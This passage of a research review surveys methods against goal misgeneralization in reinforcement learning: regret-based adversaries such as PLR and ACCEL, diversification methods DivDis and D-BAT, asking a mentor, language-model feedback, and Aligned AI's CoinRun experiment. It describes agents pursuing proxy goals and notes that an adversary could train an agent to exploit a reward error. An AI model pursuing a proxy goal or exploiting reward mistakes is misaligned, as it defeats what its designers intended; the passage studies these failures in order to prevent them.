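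A follow-up study may explain how the share of levels with randomly placed cheese interacts with the length of training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a simplified version of cheese in the corner with no inner walls, placing the cheese randomly in 40% to 70% of levels and in the corner in the rest. These shares are far above the thresholds for domain randomization, but many agents still went through a proxy stage. At first they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then they headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Only later did they go straight to the cheese. Each stage lasted a long time and ended abruptly.

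Elliott and colleagues relate the stages to complexity, which they measure, roughly, by how precisely a network's weights must be set to produce a policy. With random cheese in 60% of levels, the three stages had average complexities of 28, 126 and 329. In their theory, a simpler policy wins over a better one as long as:

> extra complexity of the better policy > (n / log n) × extra regret of the simpler policy

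Here n is the number of training episodes so far. An agent that seeks the corner loses reward only in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so its extra regret should be roughly proportional to the share of such levels. If that share halves, n has to slightly more than double before training favors the better policy. If the share is 0.1% or less, the proxy stage could easily last longer than any affordable training run.

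That fits the results for longer training, but the theory describes an idealized learner, and Elliott and colleagues say that its exact relation to how networks learn is an open problem. Their experiment also shows that the proxy stage isn't inevitable, because training skipped the corner-seeking stage when 70% of the levels had randomly placed cheese and the agents had little reason to hurry.

The timing of the diversity may also matter. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained to fetch one coloured shape in a maze and then retrained to fetch another. When later given a choice of two objects, the agents were still drawn to features of the first target, even if the second target didn't share them. If the two targets did share a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about whatever was new in the second.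 This suggests that a designer should vary the coin's position from the start, instead of adding random coins to the training of an agent that already runs right. The evidence is indirect, though, because the second stage never penalized agents for seeking the first target, whereas a CoinRun level with the coin elsewhere does penalize running past it.

### How an adversary finds the rare levels

Domain randomization meets distinguishing levels only as often as they occur in the mixture. An adversary can make the agent practise them far more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods of this kind. The simpler one, *prioritized level replay* (PLR), keeps a store of 4,096 levels and works as follows:

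1. It draws a batch of new levels from the training mixture and runs the current agent in them without training it.
2. It estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest regret in the store, discarding others to make room.
3. In other rounds, it draws levels from the store, favouring those with high regret, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates.

An agent that seeks the corner soon masters the levels with the cheese in the corner, so its regret on them falls and they drop out of the store. Levels with the cheese elsewhere keep their high regret and stay in the store, so the agent keeps training on them until it learns to fetch the cheese there too.

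After each round of training, the second method, ACCEL, also makes random changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the agent's regret in the altered levels and stores those with high regret. In the main experiments, these changes never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, or changed the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore make many similar levels from a distinguishing level, but couldn't turn a normal level into a distinguishing one.

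Both methods give more weight to rare exceptions, as an invariance penalty would in CoinRun. But they don't need domain labels, because they use the agent's regret to identify the levels that matter.

The method depends on estimating regret, which requires knowing how well the best possible policy would do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimates. The practical one takes the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level and subtracts its current average there. The other is exact, because a program solves each level first. The program finds a shortest path in the two cheese mazes and compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect things in keys and chests. A designer who could solve every level with a program would have little need to train an agent, so the exact version stands in for better estimates that might exist one day.

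### How far the adversaries lowered the share

In cheese in the corner, every adversarial method succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, a tenth of what domain randomization needed, and some succeeded with fewer. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, held up at every share above zero that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, in all three environments:

| Environment | Share at which ordinary training worked | Smallest share at which ACCEL with exact regret worked |
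|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2% gave a great improvement; smaller shares not tried | Not tried |
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | 0.001% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | 0.001% |

At a share of 0.001%, one level in 100,000 is a distinguishing level. Going by the paper's batch sizes and training lengths, ACCEL would draw only about sixteen of these in an entire run on one of the cheese mazes. It can manage with so few because it makes modified copies of them. A separate test supports this explanation: a version of ACCEL did worse when its modifications put the cheese back in its usual place most of the time.

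The other combinations were less robust, and PLR with the practical estimate was the weakest overall. Each of these had its own threshold, below which the adversary found too few distinguishing levels and the agent misgeneralized. The adversarial methods also took about twice as long to run as domain randomization because they must try out levels that the agent doesn't train on.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one agent from each set-up and tested it in a single maze with the cheese in every possible position. Stronger methods and larger shares generally produced agents that succeeded with the cheese in more positions, but some of the more robust agents still failed when it was in particular squares. Theorem 2 rules out such failures for a policy that meets the minimax-regret standard, so these agents had not met it.

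In another test, levels that moved the cheese out of the corner kept it within a square region around the corner, much as in the earlier maze experiment. Domain randomization did badly at every region size. The adversarial methods again selected these levels more often, and in some cases their agents found cheese anywhere in the maze. Training more often on levels with the cheese just outside the corner can therefore sometimes, but not reliably, make up for a narrow range of cheese positions.

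If the training mixture contains no distinguishing levels, PLR and the standard version of ACCEL have none to amplify. ACCEL could still prevent the failure when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let its random changes put the cheese anywhere. This helps a designer who doesn't know which proxy the agent will learn, because the adversary tests many variations and keeps those that expose a weakness. But someone still had to include the cheese's position among the things that could change, and a CoinRun designer who had never thought of moving the coin wouldn't have written that change into the generator.

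### Where the estimate of regret fails

The clearest failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than domain randomization. Its adversary selected distinguishing levels no more often than they occurred in the mixture.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the way the estimate uses past success. Suppose a mouse could open three chests in a level with many keys, but it spends its time collecting keys and always opens exactly one chest. If we ignore the time it takes, its highest reward equals its average, so its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests. In a level with many chests, the same mouse might open two on average and three at best, for an estimated regret of one. The adversary would choose the second level, although the first is the one that would correct the agent.

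This problem is smaller in the cheese mazes, because a mouse that wanders a little will sometimes reach the cheese by accident, and one success is enough to show what reward was possible. In keys and chests, a high reward requires a sequence of correct moves, which rarely happens by chance when there are few chests. ACCEL made the problem worse because it can copy levels, and it filled its store with variations of the wrong ones. PLR, which can only replay levels it has already drawn, was affected less.

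The formula seems to have a more general weakness, because the more consistently an agent ignores the intended goal, the less evidence it produces that it could have done better. An agent that had only touched coins at the end of a level would have an estimated regret of zero in exactly the levels it needs to train on.

Researchers are actively working on better estimates of regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) replaces the record of past success with the critic's predictions of future reward, and estimates regret from drops in those predictions during an episode. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.9 once the agent has picked up a key, and only 0.2 after it has wandered off, the agent has apparently lost 0.7.

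They tested this in mazes where some levels hide the goal behind a locked door. In the small mazes, PLR did very poorly with either of two older estimates, one of them close to the practical estimate used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. With the new estimate, PLR did better than every other existing method they compared. In larger mazes, levels that require the key were harder to find by random sampling. There, a generator that learned to build each level as the agent explored it did much better than PLR or ACCEL, but training took about four times as long.

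These mazes test whether an agent can learn a difficult skill, and Mead and colleagues didn't test for goal misgeneralization. The new estimate might help in keys and chests, because it resembles their problem. But the estimate assigns zero regret to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid wasting time on impossible ones. An agent that always runs past the coin has never solved a level with the coin elsewhere, so the estimate could exclude the levels that would correct the agent. The critic may also have learned a proxy of its own, as it had in CoinRun.

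Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more capable, adversaries built from them should get better at finding or constructing the rare levels that expose a wrong goal. This would be an exception to Ngo and colleagues' warning that better generalization can make an agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. In keys and chests, however, the more flexible adversary did more harm than the simpler one. A more capable adversary helps only if regret is measured accurately enough to guide its search.

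### What the method assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that one of the two assumptions behind the adversarial methods is that the designer can train the agent on a distinguishing situation once it is found. A level generator makes this easy, and simulators or learned world models may extend it to more realistic tasks. Some situations can't be produced before deployment, and for those the researchers suggest other methods, such as an agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

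The second assumption is that the reward is correct in those situations. In CoinRun and the mazes it is, because a coin or a piece of cheese earns the same reward wherever it lies. A reward function for a complicated task is more likely to contain mistakes in unusual cases, since its designers will have checked the common ones first. Minimax regret could make such a mistake more harmful. If an error gives a large reward for strange behaviour in one rare level, an agent that behaves sensibly will score far below the maximum there. The level then has high regret, and the adversary would keep choosing it until the agent learned to exploit the error. In ordinary training, the agent might not see that level often enough for the mistake to matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and look for behaviour that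 is safe despite the uncertainty.

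## What can be done when the training data never separates the two goals?

When every training situation rewards both goals equally, the information that separates them has to come from outside the labelled data. For classifiers, the main approach is to train several models that disagree on unlabelled data (hypothesis diversification) and then choose one of them (disambiguation). Researchers working on agents have tried looser approaches, in which the agent asks a supervisor for help or a language model judges its behaviour.

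Lee and colleagues observe that many models can have almost no error on the same labelled data. Held-out examples of the same kind can't be used to rank these models, because all of them get those right too. Ordinary training returns one of them, usually the simplest. An invariance penalty doesn't help when both goals are equally reliable in every domain, because it is then zero for both. Unlabelled data makes it practical to keep several candidates, because models that give the same answers on it can be treated as one. The unlabelled data must therefore include cases that separate the goals, such as pictures of cows on sand or levels with the coin in the middle, though nobody has to label them in advance.

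### Two ways of making models disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains a single network with several outputs, called *heads*, which share everything except the last layer. It minimizes:

> Σᵢ (error of head i on the labelled data) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σᵢ (gap between head i's label shares and the expected ones)

MI is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data:

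> MI(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (pᵢ(a) · pⱼ(b)) ], summed over all pairs of labels a and b.

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs to which head i gives label a and head j gives label b, while pᵢ(a) and pⱼ(b) are the shares for each head alone. The mutual information is zero when the heads' answers are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. If each head answers "cow" for half of the pictures, independent heads agree on half of them. A head that answered "cow" for every new picture would also be independent of the other head, and the last term prevents this. The expected label shares usually come from the labelled data. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two extra terms.

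Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, aim for as much disagreement as possible. Their method, D-BAT, trains a first network in the ordinary way. It then trains a second, separate network to minimize:

> (error on the labelled data) + α · (average over unlabelled inputs of −log [ p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0) ])

p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the networks would pick different labels if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. If both give label 1 a probability of 0.9, this is 0.18, and the penalty is 1.7. If the second network lowers its probability for label 1 to 0.1, the figure rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.2. The number α sets how much disagreement counts.

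Lee and colleagues point out that disagreement, the measure Pagliardini and colleagues use, doesn't by itself prove that two models have learned different things, because a model that always gives the opposite answer to another still relies on the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that mutual information, the measure Lee and colleagues use, is as high for two models that always disagree as for two that always agree, so it treats complete disagreement as no diversity.

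### Which classifier does each method find?

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, by Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, shows with a two-dimensional example that both arguments can be right. The inputs are points in a square centred on the origin. The labelled points lie only in the top-left quadrant, where the label is 0, and the bottom-right quadrant, where it is 1. The intended rule labels the right half 1, and the proxy rule labels the bottom half 1. Both rules fit the labelled data perfectly but disagree in the top-right and bottom-left quadrants. Every model must be a straight line through the centre. Benoit and colleagues assume that ordinary training finds the proxy rule, and ask which second model each method finds.

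The answer depends on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled points on which the two rules disagree. When the mix rate is 1, all the unlabelled points lie in the two disputed quadrants. D-BAT then looks for a line that fits the labelled data and disagrees with the proxy rule at every unlabelled point, and only the intended rule does both. DivDis looks for a line that disagrees with the proxy rule at half of these points, so it chooses the diagonal that cuts each disputed quadrant in two.

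When the unlabelled points cover all four quadrants evenly, the mix rate is 0.5. The intended rule contradicts the proxy rule at exactly half of these points, and DivDis finds the intended rule. D-BAT still optimizes for disagreement with the proxy rule everywhere, including in the quadrants where the proxy rule is correct. If disagreement has enough weight, D-BAT learns the reverse of the proxy rule, which gets every labelled example wrong.

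| Mix rate | D-BAT's second model | DivDis's second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended rule, 100% correct over the whole square | Diagonal line, 75% correct |
| 0.5 | Proxy rule reversed, 50% correct | Intended rule, 100% correct |

The DivDis line turns gradually between these two cases. Its angle with the horizontal is 45° at a mix rate of 1, about 56° at 0.75, and 90° at 0.5, where it matches the intended rule. These results come from a version of DivDis that trains its models one after the other. The usual version, which trains the heads together, also learns the intended rule at a mix rate of 0.5 but not at 1.

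This explains much of the dispute. Lee and colleagues used an example with unlabelled points in all four quadrants. Pagliardini and colleagues adapted it to argue against mutual information, but drew the unlabelled points only from the disputed quadrants. Each group's example had the mix rate at which its own method works.

### Results under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on standard datasets from which they had removed every exception to the shortcut. In their version of Waterbirds, all the waterbirds in the labelled data are on water and all the landbirds are on land, while the unlabelled pictures include every combination. They trained two heads and chose between them with 16 labels, spent on the unlabelled examples where the heads disagreed most. The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, in percent, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut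 a model handles worst:

| Task and shortcut | Guessing | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird, background | 50.0 | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA: open mouth, lipstick | 50.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA: attractiveness, smile | 50.0 | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| MultiNLI: contradiction between sentences, negative words | 33.3 | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

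JTT, short for "just train twice", trains a model, finds the examples it got wrong and gives them more weight in a second round. Group DRO minimizes the error on the worst group in the training data. Both methods need some training examples that separate the two goals, and here there are none, so Lee and colleagues expected them to fail. Neither method had the unlabelled data that DivDis used.

A fairer comparison gives the other methods some labels from the new setting. Lee and colleagues added up to 128 labelled examples to ordinary training. In a separate test, they used the examples to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either method with 128. Diversification is essential to this result. When they trained two ordinary networks independently on the Waterbirds task and chose between them in the same way, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%,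 because both networks had learned to rely on the background.

DivDis did worse than other methods on a third pair of CelebA attributes, with wavy hair as the label and high cheekbones as the shortcut. It scored 67.1%, against 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for Group DRO. Ordinary training did fairly well there, so the network's inductive bias may already have favoured the intended feature. DivDis can also do worse when the training data contains exceptions to the shortcut. On the usual version of CelebA, with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, DivDis scored 55.0% and JTT 81.1%.

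The number of labels needed depends on how they are chosen. In a task that joins a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck, one label was enough when Lee and colleagues picked the example with the most disagreement, while random picking took about 32. For random picking, they prove that the following number of labels is enough to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ:

> 2 · (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

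Δ is the difference in accuracy between the best head and the next best. With two heads and a probability of 95%, the formula gives 36 labels if the accuracies differ by 50 points, and 877 if they differ by 10. Labeling randomly chosen examples is therefore a poor choice when the new setting rarely separates the goals. A person could also choose a head without labels by looking at which part of a picture each head relies on. That worked for the joined pictures, where the digit and the vehicle are in different places, but it requires the person to recognize the right feature.

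The gain from DivDis was much smaller with a shortcut that arose naturally, the chest tubes in many X-rays of collapsed lungs. Lee and colleagues measured how well the models ranked untreated patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary training scored 0.717 and DivDis 0.737. They had balanced the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a tube, which a designer could do only after suspecting that the tube might be a shortcut.

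D-BAT also gave large gains. Pagliardini and colleagues made a version of Coloured MNIST in which each of the ten digits always has its own colour. On digits with random colours, ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy and the better of D-BAT's networks reached 90.2%. They also tested D-BAT with unlabelled data that differed from the test data. In a task with joined digits and vehicles, the unlabelled pictures showed animals and other objects, but no cars or trucks. Accuracy was 50.0% with ordinary training, 58.0% with D-BAT using these pictures, and 73.3% with D-BAT using pictures from the test setting. Unlabelled data from a related setting can therefore help, but here it gave only about a third of the benefit of data from the test setting.

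### What the methods depend on

Benoit and colleagues repeated their mix-rate experiment with joined digits and vehicles. D-BAT again worked best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 points lower at other rates. Adjusting the weight on disagreement didn't restore the lost accuracy. As the mix rate approached zero, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance. This must happen with any method of this kind, because the unlabelled data then no longer separates the two features.

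This is a practical problem because a designer without labels doesn't know the mix rate. The unlabelled Waterbirds pictures in Lee and colleagues' main test had a mix rate of 0.5, the best rate for DivDis, because the dataset's creators had balanced the backgrounds. Real-world data would rarely have that mix rate. Benoit and colleagues suggest combining the two losses according to an estimate of the mix rate, or collecting data with a suitable one. The second option would be easy in CoinRun, where the designer controls the level generator.

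However, the 30-point drop may be an extreme case. Benoit and colleagues also tested both methods on faces from CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. D-BAT scored 84.6% at a mix rate of 1 and 82.8% at 0.5, while DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1%. Each method did better at its predicted rate, but its score was less than two points lower at the other rate. Pagliardini and colleagues also report 94.8% for D-BAT on joined pictures of digits and clothes. They describe the unlabelled pictures as combining the two halves at random, which means a mix rate of 0.5.

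The choice of network also affects accuracy. Benoit and colleagues tried both methods with a range of architectures and kinds of pretraining, on Waterbirds with complete correlation and on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and a network's accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict how well it would do. The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. In one test with D-BAT, a simple network scored 89.2% and a ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. With the same labelled data but different unlabelled data, the simple network scored 55.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 77.0%.

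Learning more models didn't make up for a poor network, although one of them could have found the intended feature. On the Waterbirds task, D-BAT's best model scored 57.1% with two, three, four or five models, and DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. DivDis got worse with 64 heads.

Training many models that disagree with one another doesn't guarantee that any of them will find the intended feature. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n unlabelled inputs, there can be 2n − 1 models that all do no better than guessing, even though any two agree on at most half of the inputs. Suppose there are four inputs, and the correct labels are 0000. Any two of the seven models that answer 1111, 0101, 1010, 0011, 1100, 0110 and 1001 agree on at most two inputs, and none gets more than two right. Diversification works only because networks tend to learn regular features such as shape and colour instead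 of arbitrary lists of answers. It still relies on the inductive bias that caused the original problem, but it needs only one of the models to find the intended feature.

Adding prediction heads may help when there are more features to find. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on an existing task that joins four small pictures, each of which predicts the label perfectly in training. Going from two heads to four raised the best head's accuracy on the second picture from 66.5% to 75.1%. But on the hardest picture, an object from the CIFAR collection, the best of the four heads was right only 53.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. CoinRun also has several candidate goals, including reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right, and the intended one might be the hardest to learn.

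Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone always picks the best model, so their figures leave out mistakes in that choice. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that if new inputs look obviously different from the training data, the second network can learn to recognize them and reverse its answers on them. It then satisfies both parts of the objective while still relying on the shortcut.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) builds on D-BAT but does not need a separate unlabelled dataset. This would be useful where the training data contains some unusual cases. If the two goals are completely correlated in the training data, it is hard to see how the method could reliably separate them, because no training example does. The company Aligned AI has also developed an algorithm that learns several interpretations of ambiguous data.

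### From classifiers to agents

DivDis and D-BAT would need some adaptation for agents, because two agents with the same goal can choose different actions, for instance by taking different routes around an obstacle. It might be simpler to diversify a model that predicts whether a level ended in success. One head could learn "the agent touched the coin" and another "the agent reached the end", and a person would need to judge only a few levels in which the agent did one without the other. That could be far fewer than the roughly 2,000 rewarded levels with random coins in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, though the designer would still need unrewarded levels with random coins.

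The experiments below keep a single agent and get the extra information from a supervisor or a judge, instead of training models to disagree.

### Asking a mentor for help

An agent with the wrong goal could hand over control whenever it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on the usual levels, with the coin at the end, and a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and each time it asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

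Trinh and colleagues compared several rules for when the agent should ask. Five rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, for example asking whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Two others used an anomaly detector, a program trained to recognize normal observations from the usual levels. One version of the detector took the raw image as input, and the other took the agent's internal representation of it. The researchers measured how often the agent got the coin for a given frequency of requests.

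Every rule did better than never asking, and the anomaly detectors did better than the rules based on uncertainty. But asking at random moments clearly beat all five uncertainty rules and roughly matched the detectors. The uncertain agent mostly asked when it had reached the right-hand wall and the level hadn't ended, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle. This would be expected of an agent whose proxy goal is to go right, since it has no reason to hesitate beside a coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so many came before the agent had made its mistake.

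Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the random-coin levels themselves to see how much better a rule for when to call the mentor could be. Both did far better than the other rules. The controller given the raw image called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller given only the agent's internal representation called the mentor 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, because it had learned to call near ledges, where the coin often was.

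Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, no rule based on that state could detect a misplaced coin. The evidence is suggestive, but it only shows what one controller learned to use from the network's second-to-last layer. The claim also fits poorly with Langosco and colleagues' "invisible coin" baseline, which suggested that the coin has some influence on agents trained this way.

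Asking for help would also be harder in practice than in the experiment. The mentor had trained in the test setting and was always available, and the agent faced no penalty for asking. The mentor took over for only one step at a time, and the agent learned nothing from its help, so it would have to keep asking. Models trained to disagree might provide a better signal for when to ask, because a coin-seeking agent and an end-seeking agent would act differently at the coin. Trinh and colleagues didn't test this, but it resembles the version of de Haan and colleagues' method that queries an expert in states where its candidate policies choose different actions.

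### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the supervisor's job to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. They used Langosco and colleagues' maze, in which a mouse learns to go to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the mouse with the ordinary reward for 50 million steps, then show GPT-4 300 of its runs and ask how its behaviour might fail to generalize.
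2. Build mazes that follow GPT-4's suggestion of moving the cheese, and record 158 runs of the mouse in them without training it.
3. Ask GPT-4 which run it prefers in each of 1,800 pairs, and train a reward model on its answers.
4. Return to the original mazes and train the mouse for another 25 million steps with the new reward model.

In 80% of queries, GPT-4's output included the problem that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. In the example that Nait El Barj and Sautory print, this was one of eight possible problems, alongside moving walls and fake cheeses. They pursued only this one, which they already knew to be the cause, but a designer who didn't know would have had to check all eight.

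GPT-4 was an imperfect but useful judge. In 77% of cases, it correctly identified whether a run reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. It also tended to choose whichever run came second, so Nait El Barj and Sautory asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

They repeated the experiment with the cheese confined during training to regions of size 1 to 10 around the corner. For seven of the ten sizes, the new mouse found randomly placed cheese more often than a mouse trained throughout on the ordinary reward. The gain was largest at size 4. The new mouse did no better at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training.

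GPT-4's mistakes had little to do with the failure at size 1, so a newer model would probably not fix it. The last stage of training took place in the original mazes, where the cheese is always in the corner. Even a perfect reward model would reward going to the corner and going to the cheese equally there, and the ordinary reward was already correct. For the reward model to help when the two goals are completely correlated, it would have to be used to train the mouse in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Nait El Barj and Sautory had ruled this out because they wanted a method for cases where the designer can't change the training environment. But they had already built such mazes to collect the runs for GPT-4.

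### What each method must know about the new setting

Domain generalization proper allows no data from the new domain. All four methods get information from it, though in different ways:

| Method | What it needs from the new setting | What identifies the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Unlabelled data, ideally with a mix rate near 0.5 | A few labels, or a person who inspects the models |
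| D-BAT | Unlabelled data from the new setting or a related one, ideally with a mix rate near 1 | Labels to choose between the models |
| Asking a mentor | No data in advance | A mentor who knows the right action during use |
| Feedback from a language model | Runs in mazes with the cheese moved | A written description of the goal, and a model that can judge runs against it |

DivDis and D-BAT are closer to *domain adaptation*, in which the learner uses data from a particular new setting to prepare for it. Access to that data explains how they can succeed where invariance methods can't, and makes direct comparisons between the two groups misleading. The language-model method comes close to ordinary training diversity, because someone has to create the distinguishing situations before the language model can judge them. Asking a mentor is the only one of the four methods that needs no sample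 of the new setting beforehand, but the mentor has to be available while the agent is working, and the agent has to ask before doing anything that can't be undone.

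## What did Aligned AI show with concept extrapolation?

Aligned AI is a small company in Oxford that tried to solve goal misgeneralization by having an AI system learn several interpretations of its training data and then choose between them. In 2023 it reported that an agent trained this way collected more coins in CoinRun than an ordinary agent, without receiving any reward in the new levels. The improvement looks real, but the experiment doesn't support the company's claim that it solved the problem.

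Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong founded Aligned AI. Armstrong had worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)* dates the company's incorporation to 13 December 2021. The EA Forum entry *Aligned AI* describes it as a benefit corporation that aims to reduce existential risk from AI.

### Armstrong's idea

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines *concept extrapolation* as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. It is meant to deal with *model splintering*, in which the concepts behind a goal break down as the world changes. In Filan's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong gives the example of a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car. Harder cases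 have more than one reasonable answer. For instance, the everyday idea of temperature has split into a quantity in physics and the sensation of hot and cold.

Armstrong considers this problem central to AI alignment. He expects AI systems to become more capable by improving their models of the world. A goal defined in terms of the old model may then go badly wrong, so the goal has to change along with the model.

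Armstrong also makes a bolder claim, which he says he hasn't proved. Suppose an AI system learns its goal from videos of happy people. The reading that fits the data best is "produce videos like these", but a system that understands the world should also find "make actual people happy" fairly easily. A designer could then rule out the first reading and get roughly the right goal from the second. Armstrong's mathematical formulation doesn't settle whether this would work, because it is general enough to include cases where extrapolation succeeds and cases where it fails. He considers it mainly a question for experiments.

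Aligned AI learned an early lesson from pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. In the labelled pictures, both digits are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could use any of hundreds, such as the upper left curve of one zero. Unlabelled pictures show which features can vary independently. If some of them have a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the top digit and the bottom digit. Armstrong told Filan that people still have to judge that there are exactly two readings. The same is true of CoinRun, where moving the coin away from the end wall distinguishes "get the coin" from "reach the wall" but doesn't distinguish "reach the wall" from "go as far right as possible".

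### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI created HappyFaces, a test of concept extrapolation for image classifiers, and announced it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each picture shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled pictures, the word always matches the expression. The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of word and expression. Using both sets, an algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word.

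An average accuracy of 75% means little on this test, because two classifiers that both read the word would reach it on the balanced test pictures. One would always be right, and the other would be right half the time. The difficulty depends on the mix rate, which here is the share of unlabelled pictures in which word and face conflict. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% over mix rates from 0% to 30%. The company presented these as the best results so far, in a comparison that included DivDis, which works best at mix rates near 50%.

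One commenter objected that the task was a form of clustering. An algorithm could sort the pictures into four groups, use the labels to identify two of them, and assign the other two in both possible ways. Another commenter asked how to stop people from cropping out the word or the face. The company replied that it intended the benchmark as a toy model of monitoring, in which a tool would notice when features that used to occur together no longer do in a deployed system, and help the engineers responsible for that system.

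The idea spread to a public competition in France, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), which reused Aligned AI's problem but didn't test its algorithm. The competition used pictures of faces with the word "old" or "young" written over them. EffiSciences supplied 20,000 labelled pictures in which the word matched the face, and about 70,000 unlabelled ones in which they matched half the time. Competitors could submit several answers to the leaderboard, which let them find out whether they were meant to classify the face or the word.

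### The CoinRun experiment

The company's best-known result is in *CoinRun*, a paper with the subtitle "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation". Its method is called ACE, for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Armstrong, Gorman and three co-authors first trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The ACE agent also trained on levels of this kind, and then went through four further stages:

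1. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It got no reward there.
2. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin.
3. A person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one of the candidates scored highly, and picked the one that showed the intended outcome.
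4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

A "prudent" version left out the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates. The baseline was a simple program that moved right, jumping at random. Each agent then played 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the baseline |
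|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE, no human choice | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

With 50,000 levels, luck in the choice of levels can't explain these gaps. The paper also shows a level in which the standard agent leaves the coin behind and keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turns back and gets the coin. An agent whose only goal was to reach the end would have no reason to turn back, so the training evidently changed what the agent pursued, at least in some levels.

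### Was the problem solved?

The paper reports a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent, based on scores of 16.20 and 3.63 points above a baseline. Subtracting a baseline is reasonable, but the ratio is very sensitive to the standard agent's small score. If that score had been one point lower, the improvement would have been six-fold. The share of levels with a missed coin fell from 40.87% to 28.30%, a reduction of a little under a third.

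Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures separately, but the ACE experiment doesn't, so it is hard to say what the remaining 28.30% consists of. The agent might always seek the coin and often die on the way, or it might still run past some coins. The paper also doesn't include an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, which would have shown how high a score was possible.

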